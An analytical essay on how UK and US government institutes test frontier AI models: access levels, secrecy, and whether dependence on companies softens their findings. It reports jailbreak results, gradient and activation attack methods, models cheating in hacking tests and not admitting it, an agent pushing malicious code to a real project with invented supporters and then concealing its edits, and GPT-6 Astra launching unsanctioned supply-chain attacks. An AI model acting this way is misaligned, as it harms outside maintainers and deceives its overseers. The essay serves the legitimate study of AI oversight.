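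During the 2025 work on biological safeguards, OpenAI and the UK institute met roughly once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August, according to OpenAI. The company's technical staff worked with the testers on specific problems and built custom configurations in response to their findings. OpenAI also shared its internal policy guidance on biological misuse.

| Part of the work | Who controlled it |
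|---|---|
| The attacks | The UK institute, using manual and automated methods |
| The definition of biological misuse | OpenAI, through its policies |
| The prototypes and model variants | OpenAI |
| The custom test configurations | OpenAI built them, based on the institute's results |
| Sorting the vulnerability reports and choosing fixes | OpenAI |

The definition of misuse may matter most. If OpenAI's policy allowed a question that a biologist would consider dangerous, an answer to it would not have counted as a failure. The institute had the policy guidance and employs people who could spot such a gap, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether they disputed any of the guidance.

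This division of work makes sense for finding and fixing holes in a filter, since the company has to make the repairs anyway. It would be worse for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because the company would be setting the standard for its own product. In May 2026 UK AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft that covers high-risk capabilities as well as safeguards, so the same problem will probably come up there.

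### The 2023 dispute over weights and logs

When British officials began working out the access that Rishi Sunak had announced in June 2023, they wanted much more independence from the companies than this. TIME reported that they asked for the models' weights, which would have let the government examine the models more deeply than it could through conversation. The government could also have run the models on its own secure computers and tested their knowledge of classified subjects, such as nuclear secrets.

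The companies refused to share their model weights, which were their most valuable intellectual property. They had spent millions of dollars on cybersecurity to stop hostile actors from stealing their models. They also expected that if they gave the weights to one government, others would ask for the same, "democratic or not", as TIME put it. It soon became clear that the UK could run its planned tests through a chat interface. Officials dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it, partly because they wanted to keep the companies cooperative.

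If the tests ran on company computers, employees could watch them and adjust a model so that it passed while hiding unsafe behaviour. Casper and colleagues describe a general form of this weakness, in which a developer that knows the test cases can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives expert help with one could do the same with the other.

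His argument is plausible for general laboratory skills, but it depends on the model knowing roughly as much about one virus as the other. If the developer had removed material on dangerous viruses from the training data, a test on a harmless virus could overstate the danger. The AI Security Institute accepts that it needs domain experts to validate substitute tasks like these.

The promise not to keep logs is also hard to check from outside, and the institute still listed "non-logging guarantees" among its needs about a year after it opened. In the 2025 work with OpenAI, by contrast, testers showed the company what they found so that it could build better configurations and repair its filters. Both approaches can be right, because secrecy matters for a capability test that the institute wants to reuse, while the company has to see a jailbreak to fix it.

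Unlike the British compromise, the American agreements of May 2026 allow testing in classified environments. NIST's announcement doesn't specify whether the models' weights would be stored on government machines.

In TIME's January 2025 article, Irving said that testers would need far more resources to be confident that a dangerous behaviour was absent. Irving added that, with the access the institute had, some of the experiments "can only be conducted at the labs". The institute then had neither the equipment nor the expertise to examine a model's weights. Irving didn't rule out asking for the weights again, "more intensely", if the institute built a team that could use them.

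The institute's access became much deeper later in 2025, but OpenAI's list of what it supplied does not include weights or access to the model's internal calculations. No public account shows that the institute has since received either for a leading closed model, so Irving's statement probably still holds for experiments that need them.

### What API access cannot show

Casper and colleagues make the best-known academic argument that this matters. They define "black-box" access as the ability to send inputs and read outputs. "White-box" access adds the inside of the model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer) and its gradients (which show how a small change in one number would affect the result). "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the company built, tested and deployed the model.

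Their basic objection to black-box tests is that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the results depend heavily on testers' guesses about which ones will be revealing. For example, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so testers who never type the trigger will miss it.

With gradients, a tester can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, which is faster than trying thousands of prompts. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person trying plausible requests would be very unlikely to write. Testers can also alter the model's activations directly, because some faults are easier to trigger that way than through a prompt.

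White-box access may also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is harder to get from examples. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers to please them. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for a difference, but white-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier on the model's activations and see whether the classifier can detect the user's politics. If it can't, the model is less likely to be using that information. However, the classifier may have been too weak, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type are imperfect.

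*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives a partial counterargument. It treats black-box access as the minimum necessary for an audit and leaves open when auditors need more. It argues that black-box tests carry less risk, work on any model design, and show how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage is important when assessing misuse by customers. If testers get a weapon recipe by altering a model's activations, they have shown that the model contains the knowledge, but a customer with an API account couldn't extract it that way, although someone who stole the weights could.

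API testers can also borrow some white-box methods, such as using gradients to build an attack on an open-weight model and then trying it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this approach. The gap between API and white-box access is therefore smaller than the title of their paper suggests, at least for finding jailbreaks. Some of them also worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit professionally from deeper access, though this doesn't make the technical argument wrong.

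I expect the gap to be largest for a model that deliberately hides an ability, because its outputs are then the least trustworthy evidence.

### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues turned these distinctions into three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Inputs and outputs, which can include helpful-only versions and the raw chain of thought | Basic, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
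| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tuning, some internal numbers and the classifiers' responses | Substantial, such as filter thresholds and the company's test methods | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Also full activations and gradients, and direct access to the classifiers | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the test |

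The internal numbers at AL2 include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. They can save testers a huge number of attempts. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. The probability of the whole answer is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. A tester who could only read answers would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the figure almost immediately. This works best for short answers with fixed wording, because a model can express a long answer in countless ways.

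Under this scheme, the UK institute's access in 2025 was between AL1 and AL2. It had helpful-only models and switched-off filters, which count as black-box access, and classifier scores from Anthropic, which count as grey-box. The institute has also asked for fine-tuning access, another grey-box method.

Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match the standards for "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice leaves undefined. A shared scale would help readers of test reports, but the people using these levels don't yet agree on what each one includes. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026), written for the think tank RUSI, adopted the three levels and put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2. Charnock and colleagues had put both at AL1, treating the chain of thought as black-box access and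 the system prompt as minimal information. A company that promised "AL1 access" could therefore withhold both or supply both, depending on which document it followed.

### The security case against wider access

The companies' refusal in 2023 followed a recent leak. That February, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, after which nobody could recall the copies. Hurel and colleagues use this as their example of accidental exposure, one of seven security risks in their framework.

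The other six are theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the company built it, tampering, jailbreaks, stolen credentials, and accounts that stay open after a test has ended. Their matrix gives an indicative severity for each of these risks under six types of access, from simple queries to access to the computers that run the model.

Even simple queries carry some risk. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to distil OpenAI's models, which means training a new model on their answers. A tester's account with a high usage limit and no filters would be well suited to distillation if someone stole it.

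Log-probabilities save testers 30,000 attempts, but they add to the danger because they can also help a competitor learn something about the model's secret design. A model calculates its scores for tens of thousands of possible next tokens from a much shorter internal list of numbers. With enough of those scores, an outsider can work out how long the list is. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who did this with a commercial model.

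Testers' own discoveries are also sensitive. A fine-tuning dataset that brings out a dangerous ability, or a list of weaknesses in a classifier, would be valuable to an attacker. A government body that tests models from several companies would hold such material on all of them, making it an attractive target for foreign spies. To reduce this risk, the AI Security Institute divides its staff into groups that see only what they need, runs regular penetration tests on its systems, and uses code names for each main company and each pre-release exercise.

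Wider access also takes up company staff time. Staff have to build the secure connection, decide what to share, and answer questions in the weeks before a launch, when the relevant engineers are presumably busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle communication with testers, which would help more with coordination than with the technical work.

These are good reasons for care, but they support withholding the weights much more than refusing all deeper access. Casper and colleagues propose an API through which testers could run white-box methods while the weights stay on the company's servers. They also suggest secure rooms at the company's offices, and compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Neither solution is perfect. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of the model's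 internal numbers could let an outsider reconstruct the weights, and they call designing a secure and flexible API an open research problem.

Competitors could also learn trade secrets from testers who work with several companies. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

Hurel and colleagues concede that some of the threats they list are hypothetical, and most of their examples of real incidents don't involve evaluators. Their study concerns private and independent evaluators, so it applies to government institutes only by analogy. Google's support for the project might have inclined them towards caution, yet they concluded that access needs protections matched to the risk, not a "blanket restriction".

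A company can't easily investigate a suspected leak without records of what testers did, but those records would reveal the government's tests to the company. Better engineering won't remove this conflict. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did, whereas the 2023 compromise prohibited the companies from keeping logs or identifying individual testers. The testers could keep the records themselves and open them only after a suspected breach, although the company would then have to trust the testers.

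### What the institutes built themselves

The institutes have reduced their dependence on the companies mainly by building their own tests and hiring people who can run them. In June 2023 the British technology department had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had over 30 technical researchers, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. The report also claims that the institute's agents ranked among the top three on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. If so, its staff could already compete with private teams at getting a model to perform well, at least on that type of task.

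That month the institute released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use. Inspect handles the prompts, runs conversations and agents, and grades the answers. Testers can use it to give the same tasks to models from different companies without relying on any company's test software. For the o1 tests, the US institute adapted a public set of hacking challenges to run on agents based on Inspect and fixed bugs in some of the challenges.

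No company controls the UK institute's cyber ranges. The institute decides how the simulated networks work and what counts as success, and it can keep the details private so that developers can't train on them. A developer that disputes a result has to address the institute's evidence instead of just citing its own benchmark.

In-house experts can also find things that a score would not show. Specialists from the US cybersecurity agency and the NSA read the transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. In 2025 the US centre at first thought the flaws it had found in ChatGPT agent were useless to attackers, because OpenAI's security measures seemed to block them. A less skilled team might have stopped there, but the centre's experts analysed the flaws further and got past those measures by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. They used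 ChatGPT agent itself to help.

None of this gives the institutes a model to test. UK AISI lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of British computing resources among its advantages, but it can't run Claude or GPT-6 Astra on them without the weights. It can use them to practise white-box methods on models with published weights, which would prepare it for the request that Irving said it might make. For closed models, it still needs the developer to provide the connection, the usage allowance and any special version.

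The Ada Lovelace Institute came to a similar view in July 2026. It credited the UK institute with world-class technical capacity but found that the UK institute still relied on voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It again called for a dedicated regulator to have powers to compel access.

Ticong reported that Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5.1 had found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. The UK institute had the software and experts to check whether the improvement was real, but could not do so without access to the model.

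## Who sees the findings and what is published

Government testers who find a fault in a model normally tell the developer before any other outsider. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their initial findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October, and published their report in November. Customers therefore had access to the model before they could read that its safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker.

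The executive order of June 2026 guarantees developers less access to findings. Under its text in the Federal Register, agencies share their classified assessments of models' hacking ability with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". That wording lets agencies withhold an assessment even from the company whose model they tested. The order does not provide for making the assessments public.

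### From the tester to the public

Readers learn the most from the testers' own report, partly because it shows how much evidence there is for each claim. In the Sonnet report, the UK institute ranked the upgraded model first of three in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. The machine-learning result came from just two tasks. The upgraded model succeeded in two of 20 attempts at one and none of 10 at the other. The two older models failed every time.

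Suppose two equally good models make 20 attempts each and have two successes between them. The chance that both successes go to the same model is

2 × 190 / 780 ≈ 0.49

so the lead in machine learning could easily be luck. The institute also admitted that it had not run some tasks the intended number of times, and that it might have counted some technical failures as failures by the model. A one-line summary would have left all of this out.

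Developers' system cards often contain little more than one line about government testing. Anthropic covered the UK institute's test of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a single sentence of its model card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 had more detail, including the universal jailbreaks the institute found. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that card and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none from the US centre.

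Transformer suggested that the UK institute is better at this work. That may be right, since the institute has more than three times the US centre's staff. But developers write the cards, so the US centre may have reported faults that they left out, or asked them to keep its findings confidential.

Testers can also publish results without naming the models, as the UK institute did with its first results in 2024. If they report that they jailbroke four of five unnamed models, policymakers learn that the weakness is common, but a hospital choosing among the five can't tell which ones to avoid. Each company can also let its customers assume that its model was the exception.

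Some findings never come out officially. The public learned of the UK institute's early test of Google's Gemini Ultra only from TIME, and two of the magazine's sources said the test had found no significant new risks. The institute could have published that result without helping any attacker, but it had one good reason not to. If it published only reassuring results, people would read its silence about another model as bad news. To avoid that, it would need to publish something about every model or nothing about any of them.

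### What secrecy can justify

The UK institute cites security and intellectual property as its reasons for withholding test results and other information. TIME reported that this often includes whether companies acted on its findings. A third reason not to publish a fault is that attackers may still be able to exploit it.

The two governments' institutes handled their biology findings differently in the Sonnet report. They wrote that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", without explaining why. US AISI published its biology results for the same model. Its test was LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, so the scores revealed almost nothing that could help someone make a weapon. The UK's tests were probably closer to weapons work.

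If a model gives correct advice on a difficult step in making a pathogen, publishing the question and answer would help someone carry out that step. Even a score can be sensitive, because an attacker could use a ranking of how much each model helps with weapons to choose one. National security can justify withholding questions, transcripts and sometimes scores, but it is a poor reason to hide the test dates or the model version.

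Intellectual property covers details such as how a developer trained its model or set its filter thresholds, which testers with deep access may know. But a model's score on a test the government wrote is not the developer's invention. A developer can reasonably want to keep an unreleased model's abilities from competitors, though that reason mostly no longer applies after release.

For unfixed faults, the Sonnet report offers a good compromise. Both institutes gave their jailbreaks labels such as "Known Attack #2" and published how often each one worked, but not how to carry it out. With that attack, the upgraded Sonnet gave harmful help on 35.7% of requests at the first attempt, up from 25.0% for the older version. In a more exploratory test, another attack worked on 19% of requests within twenty attempts, down from 53%. Readers could see that the new model was weaker against one attack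 and stronger against the other, while attackers learned very little.

Testers can usually publish more once the developer has repaired a weakness. But if the developer can never fully repair it, as may be true of GPT-5.6's jailbreaks, testers who must wait for a full repair can never publish their findings. A fixed deadline for publishing at least the attacks' success rate would prevent this.

### Whether companies can edit or block a report

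A developer that sees the findings early can comment on them, which may improve the report. Its engineers might notice that the testers had used a broken tool. It would be more worrying if the developer could remove passages, delay publication until after a launch, or block the report.

The American agreements' terms on who sees the findings and what is published are not public. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding. The executive order makes the government's access to covered models subject to "nondisclosure requirements" but does not define them, so they could cover only trade secrets or every result.

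The Sonnet report is some evidence that developers have no veto over publication, since Anthropic had good reason to dislike its conclusions about jailbreaks. However, the published reports are a biased sample, because they exclude any that a company blocked. A company also may not need a written veto if it can refuse to hand over its next model.

In the best-documented case of someone stopping publication, the order came from government officials.

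### The US centre stops publishing

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the executive order, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the US centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed sources. The centre kept testing models internally. In May, White House officials had also told it to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

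This time OpenAI supported the centre. It had talked to officials about preserving the centre's power, and it publicly called for the centre to get more resources. Some administration officials were also upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

The official reason for the halt should have weakened on 3 August, when the White House finalised the testing framework. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still wasn't publishing its research. The centre did release draft guidance on measuring uplift that month, but general guidance can't replace an official assessment of a named model.

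The centre also has no permanent director to argue for publication. In April the White House removed the director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

The White House has also taken more control of the centre. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. If that date is right, Cairncross had already been invited to help run the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

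On 8 November, PBS News carried the Associated Press story *AP sources* (2026), in which two former government officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story did not name the office, so this may have been the October plan or a looser arrangement.

Kratsios previously opposed much of what the centre does. In July 2025 he complained that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He wanted NIST to write standards and improve measurement, and leave industry to run the tests. He may have changed his mind since, because Mythos made the administration take hacking risks more seriously.

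Moving closer to the White House could give the centre more influence. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change, and some people told the Associated Press that it might bring more money and prominence. In Transformer's account of the June export controls, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the model went offline, but its evaluations had little effect on the decision. Officials in the White House would probably find it easier to be heard.

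The public still sees no evidence from a private hearing. The centre's findings might have supported the order against Anthropic, or they might have shown that the danger was no greater than with other models. Without the findings, outsiders can't judge whether the order had a sound technical basis.

Critics told the Associated Press that they feared officials would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Political pressure could also hurt a company, since an administration feuding with a developer might welcome an alarming result about its model. The Associated Press report described no finding that officials had changed. But any assessment of the centre's independence now has to consider pressure from the White House as well as from the companies.

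### The unpublished framework

The framework that the White House finalised in August allows even more secrecy. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say that they took part. OpenAI's submission of GPT-6 Astra is public knowledge because its chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed it. If another developer says nothing, the public can't tell whether its model passed, failed or was never submitted.

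Companies got to discuss the framework with the government before the public could read it. A White House official said industry partners would attend a meeting about it on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for an unclassified explanation of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that customers might turn to Chinese models if American ones seemed subject to sudden restrictions from a "black-box" process. Secrecy could therefore hurt American developers too, even though it spares them bad publicity.

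The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret. If the NSA published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models on it, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it. These arguments don't apply to the rules on who sees the results, how long the government keeps access or whether a developer can appeal.

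Outsiders could also check the secret part without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists wants to add federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on money from the developers. The public would still have to trust the results, but the NSA would no longer be the only body checking the NSA's work.

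Congress may have more success than the lawsuit did. Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs had promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. With a majority, Democrats can issue subpoenas and no longer have to rely on letters. The administration could still insist on showing them the framework in private.

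### What would make a published result interpretable

Suppose a system card states that government testers "did not see the model complete the attack", and that the model in fact succeeds 30% of the time when it tries. One group of testers has a version that refuses half the time and a window long enough for five attempts. Its chance of success on each attempt is 15%, so the chance that the testers see no success is

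0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44

Another group has a safeguard-free version and enough time for twenty attempts. For that group the chance is

0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

Both groups could honestly write the same sentence. It would be weak evidence from the first group and very strong evidence from the second, but the reader can't tell which group wrote it. If the card also leaves out which version was tested, the reader can't tell whether the result applies to the model on sale.

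Publishing seven facts would solve most of this problem. The Sonnet report omits several of them, even though it is one of the most detailed reports either government has published about a single model.

| Fact to publish | What the 2024 Sonnet report gives |
|---|---|
| The exact version, and how it differs from the released one | The name of the public version, but also a reference to "a pre-deployment version" |
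| Which safeguards were on, and how often the model refused | Compliance rates in the safeguard tests, but no clear statement for the capability tests |
| The first and last day of access | "A limited period" |
| The tools, limits, number of attempts and margin of error | Most of this |
| What the testers withheld, and why | That the UK withheld its biology findings, but no reason |
| Who saw the findings before publication, and what changed as a result | That Anthropic received initial findings, but nothing about any changes |
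| Which faults the developer has fixed, and whether anyone retested them | Nothing |

The missing facts would fit on less than a page, and almost none of them would help an attacker. The main exception is information about fixes, because testers may have to wait until a fault is fixed before they mention it. Even after a classified test, an agency could publish the model's name, the version, the dates of access and which safeguards were on without revealing any of the test questions.

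## Whether dependence makes testers hold back criticism

Critics of voluntary testing worry that a tester who can lose access to a company's models will soften, delay or omit criticism of that company. This could happen even if the tester had the right model version and plenty of time to test it.

Testers can have a reason to hold back criticism even if the company never threatens them. Suppose a tester thinks that publishing an awkward finding would raise the chance of losing access by 5 percentage points, and values future access at 20 times the benefit of publishing. The expected loss then equals the benefit (0.05 × 20 = 1). If the tester thinks the risk is any higher, staying silent looks better, even if the company would never have retaliated.

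If testers hold back criticism to protect their access, they would probably be most open in criticizing models whose weights anyone can download, since no company can take those away. They would be most likely to leave out facts that only they and the company know, because nobody else would notice.

The risk a tester takes also depends on what they criticise. Companies describe bad behaviour by their own models in their system cards, so a tester who reports more of it takes a fairly small risk. It is riskier to criticise the company's conduct, for example by saying that it ignored a warning, released a model too soon or misled its customers.

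### What officials have said

The most direct testimony comes from TIME's account of the 2023 dispute over model weights. British officials came to believe it was "far more important to keep the labs friendly and collaborative" than to antagonise them and risk losing access. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told the magazine, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs." He added that such relationships were hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

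These remarks are good evidence of a motive. But the officials had dropped a request for access, which is different from changing a finding, and Irving did not say that anyone had toned down a report. He also said the institute would ask for the weights again if it needed them.

TIME identified a second motive for holding back criticism. The British government hopes that AI will help a struggling economy, and the heads of the big AI companies can expand or withdraw their business in Britain. A law that forced companies to hand over their models would not remove this motive.

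The government responded mildly to losing access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and did not criticise Anthropic. According to The Next Web, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute continued to work closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had just tested GPT-6 Astra. If the White House had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, blaming the company would have been unfair. Ministers may also have kept quiet because they were lobbying to get access back. If so, they held back criticism for the sake of access, but they were politicians rather than testers, and Washington controlled that access at least as much as Anthropic did.

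According to MLex, the Ada Lovelace Institute's July 2026 report found the UK's AI Security Institute reliant on companies' cooperation and "disconnected from regulatory action". The report called for a regulator that could set conditions for a model's release and intervene when someone identified harm. Nobody seriously disputes the reliance, but the report does not establish that it changes what the AI Security Institute writes. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew, which is a fair description of the incentive.

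No current or former tester appears to have said publicly that either government body altered or suppressed a finding to please a company. The former American officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November described the White House's influence over the US centre. The lack of testimony is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because staff handle confidential material and many will want to keep working in a small field.

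### Findings that embarrassed partner companies

The joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an early counterexample. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI reported that users could "routinely" circumvent the model's safeguards, which customers were relying on. Both institutes had signed or informal arrangements with Anthropic and could have described the result much more vaguely.

In July 2026 the UK institute published results on cheating, which it defined as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model the institute tested had tried to cheat in some runs of its hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards. The institute named the models, but a finding about every company's models is less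 likely to anger any one company.

The findings published that August concerned one exercise, which compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capability.

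On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. The institute stopped the runs within an hour and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to argue for it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. According to Scientific American, the institute called this its clearest example so far of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

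This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the institute is willing to embarrass its partners. The institute was partly admitting its own mistake, and it had little choice about disclosing what happened. Agents in its own test had targeted real people, GitHub had to help remove what they left behind, and the maintainer had already seen the code.

AISI accepted much of the blame. It had not told the agents to keep away from outsiders, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. OpenAI also noted that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the open internet. These caveats help the companies, but they seem correct. AISI also reported, however, that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

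The September report on GPT-6 Astra is better evidence because the institute was not explaining an accident of its own. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute tested the model before release with its cyber classifiers off. To avoid another incident, it used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole test environment. No action could therefore reach a real system. The prompt asked the agent only to complete a cyber evaluation.

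A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on, such as an open-source library. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported these rates of completed attacks on targets outside the test's scope:

| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

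The first two rates are consistent with 14 attacks in 48 runs and 3 attacks in 48 runs. If that guess is right and the runs were independent, two models equally likely to attack would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked permission. The institute warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

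These results contradicted the message of OpenAI's launch. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported OpenAI's claim that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also described Astra as much less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests. The tests were different, so both sets of results could be accurate. Still, a tester anxious to please OpenAI would have had good reason to withhold a comparison in which the new flagship did worse than the model it replaced.

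As Socket pointed out, OpenAI included the independent findings on simulated supply-chain attacks in its system card, though not in its launch announcement. OpenAI had therefore already accepted some publicity for the behaviour, which made it safer for the institute to follow with a full report.

### Softening and delay

A tester can report everything accurately and still help a company by choosing what to emphasise. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, complained that the institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview "emphasised increased capabilities as much as risks". A hacking result can warn network defenders and also advertise the model to buyers who want a powerful security tool.

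AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had planted no route for an attacker. With their safeguards disabled, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

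But the institute also published details that made the result less impressive. No human or AI team responded to the attacks, the network had no real users, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than the designers had intended. If the institute had wanted to flatter OpenAI, it could easily have given these details less prominence.

Delay is easier to check because AISI dates its publications or lists them in order. The table uses those dates and the models' release dates.

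| Model | Time from release or announcement to the institute's report | Awkward finding |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 28 days | Jailbreaks routinely worked |
| o1, 2024 | 13 days | None about safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Within 6 days | None about safeguards |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | No more than about 12 days | Six hours' work produced a universal jailbreak |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 25 days | Unrequested attacks on simulated targets |

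The two slowest reports both had awkward findings, as the claim predicts, but the report on GPT-5.5's jailbreak came out quickly. With only five cases, the pattern could easily be chance. Difficult reports can also take longer for good reasons, since a developer needs time to repair a safeguard and people have to read long transcripts to test for deceptive behaviour.

There are also few recorded cases of developers retaliating. Anthropic gave the institute much deeper access in 2025, after the critical Sonnet report. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release, although the institute had published the unflattering comparison only weeks earlier. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 soon after the August report, but a request from Washington is the more likely cause. These cases probably give testers less reason to worry about publishing a bad result, though the testers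 involved could not have known the outcomes in advance.

After losing access to Mythos 5.1, the institute continued to write about Anthropic, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the supply-chain attack. By then it had less access to lose, so this is a weaker test than the Astra report of whether dependence makes it hold back criticism. But it still had something at stake, because it wanted access to Anthropic's next model.

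### Criticism of companies' conduct

Nearly all of these published criticisms concern how a model behaves or how well its safeguards work. Statements by the institute that a named company acted badly are much harder to find.

The clearest example is Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. A Google spokesperson gave the impression that the UK institute had tested the model before release, but the company later said it had shared the model only after release. The institute must have known when it received the model, but the public learned this from Google. The parliamentarians who accused Google of breaking its promises could be blunt because they didn't depend on the company for access.

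The institute has been similarly restrained about short testing windows and the configuration issue that kept it from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Its November letter to Andy Burnham about the risks of companies' internal use of models described the industry in general. Burnham's office was also polite. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that the prime minister pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the risks, asked AI companies to be "transparent and responsible", and offered the institute's expertise "to support them" with independent evaluation.

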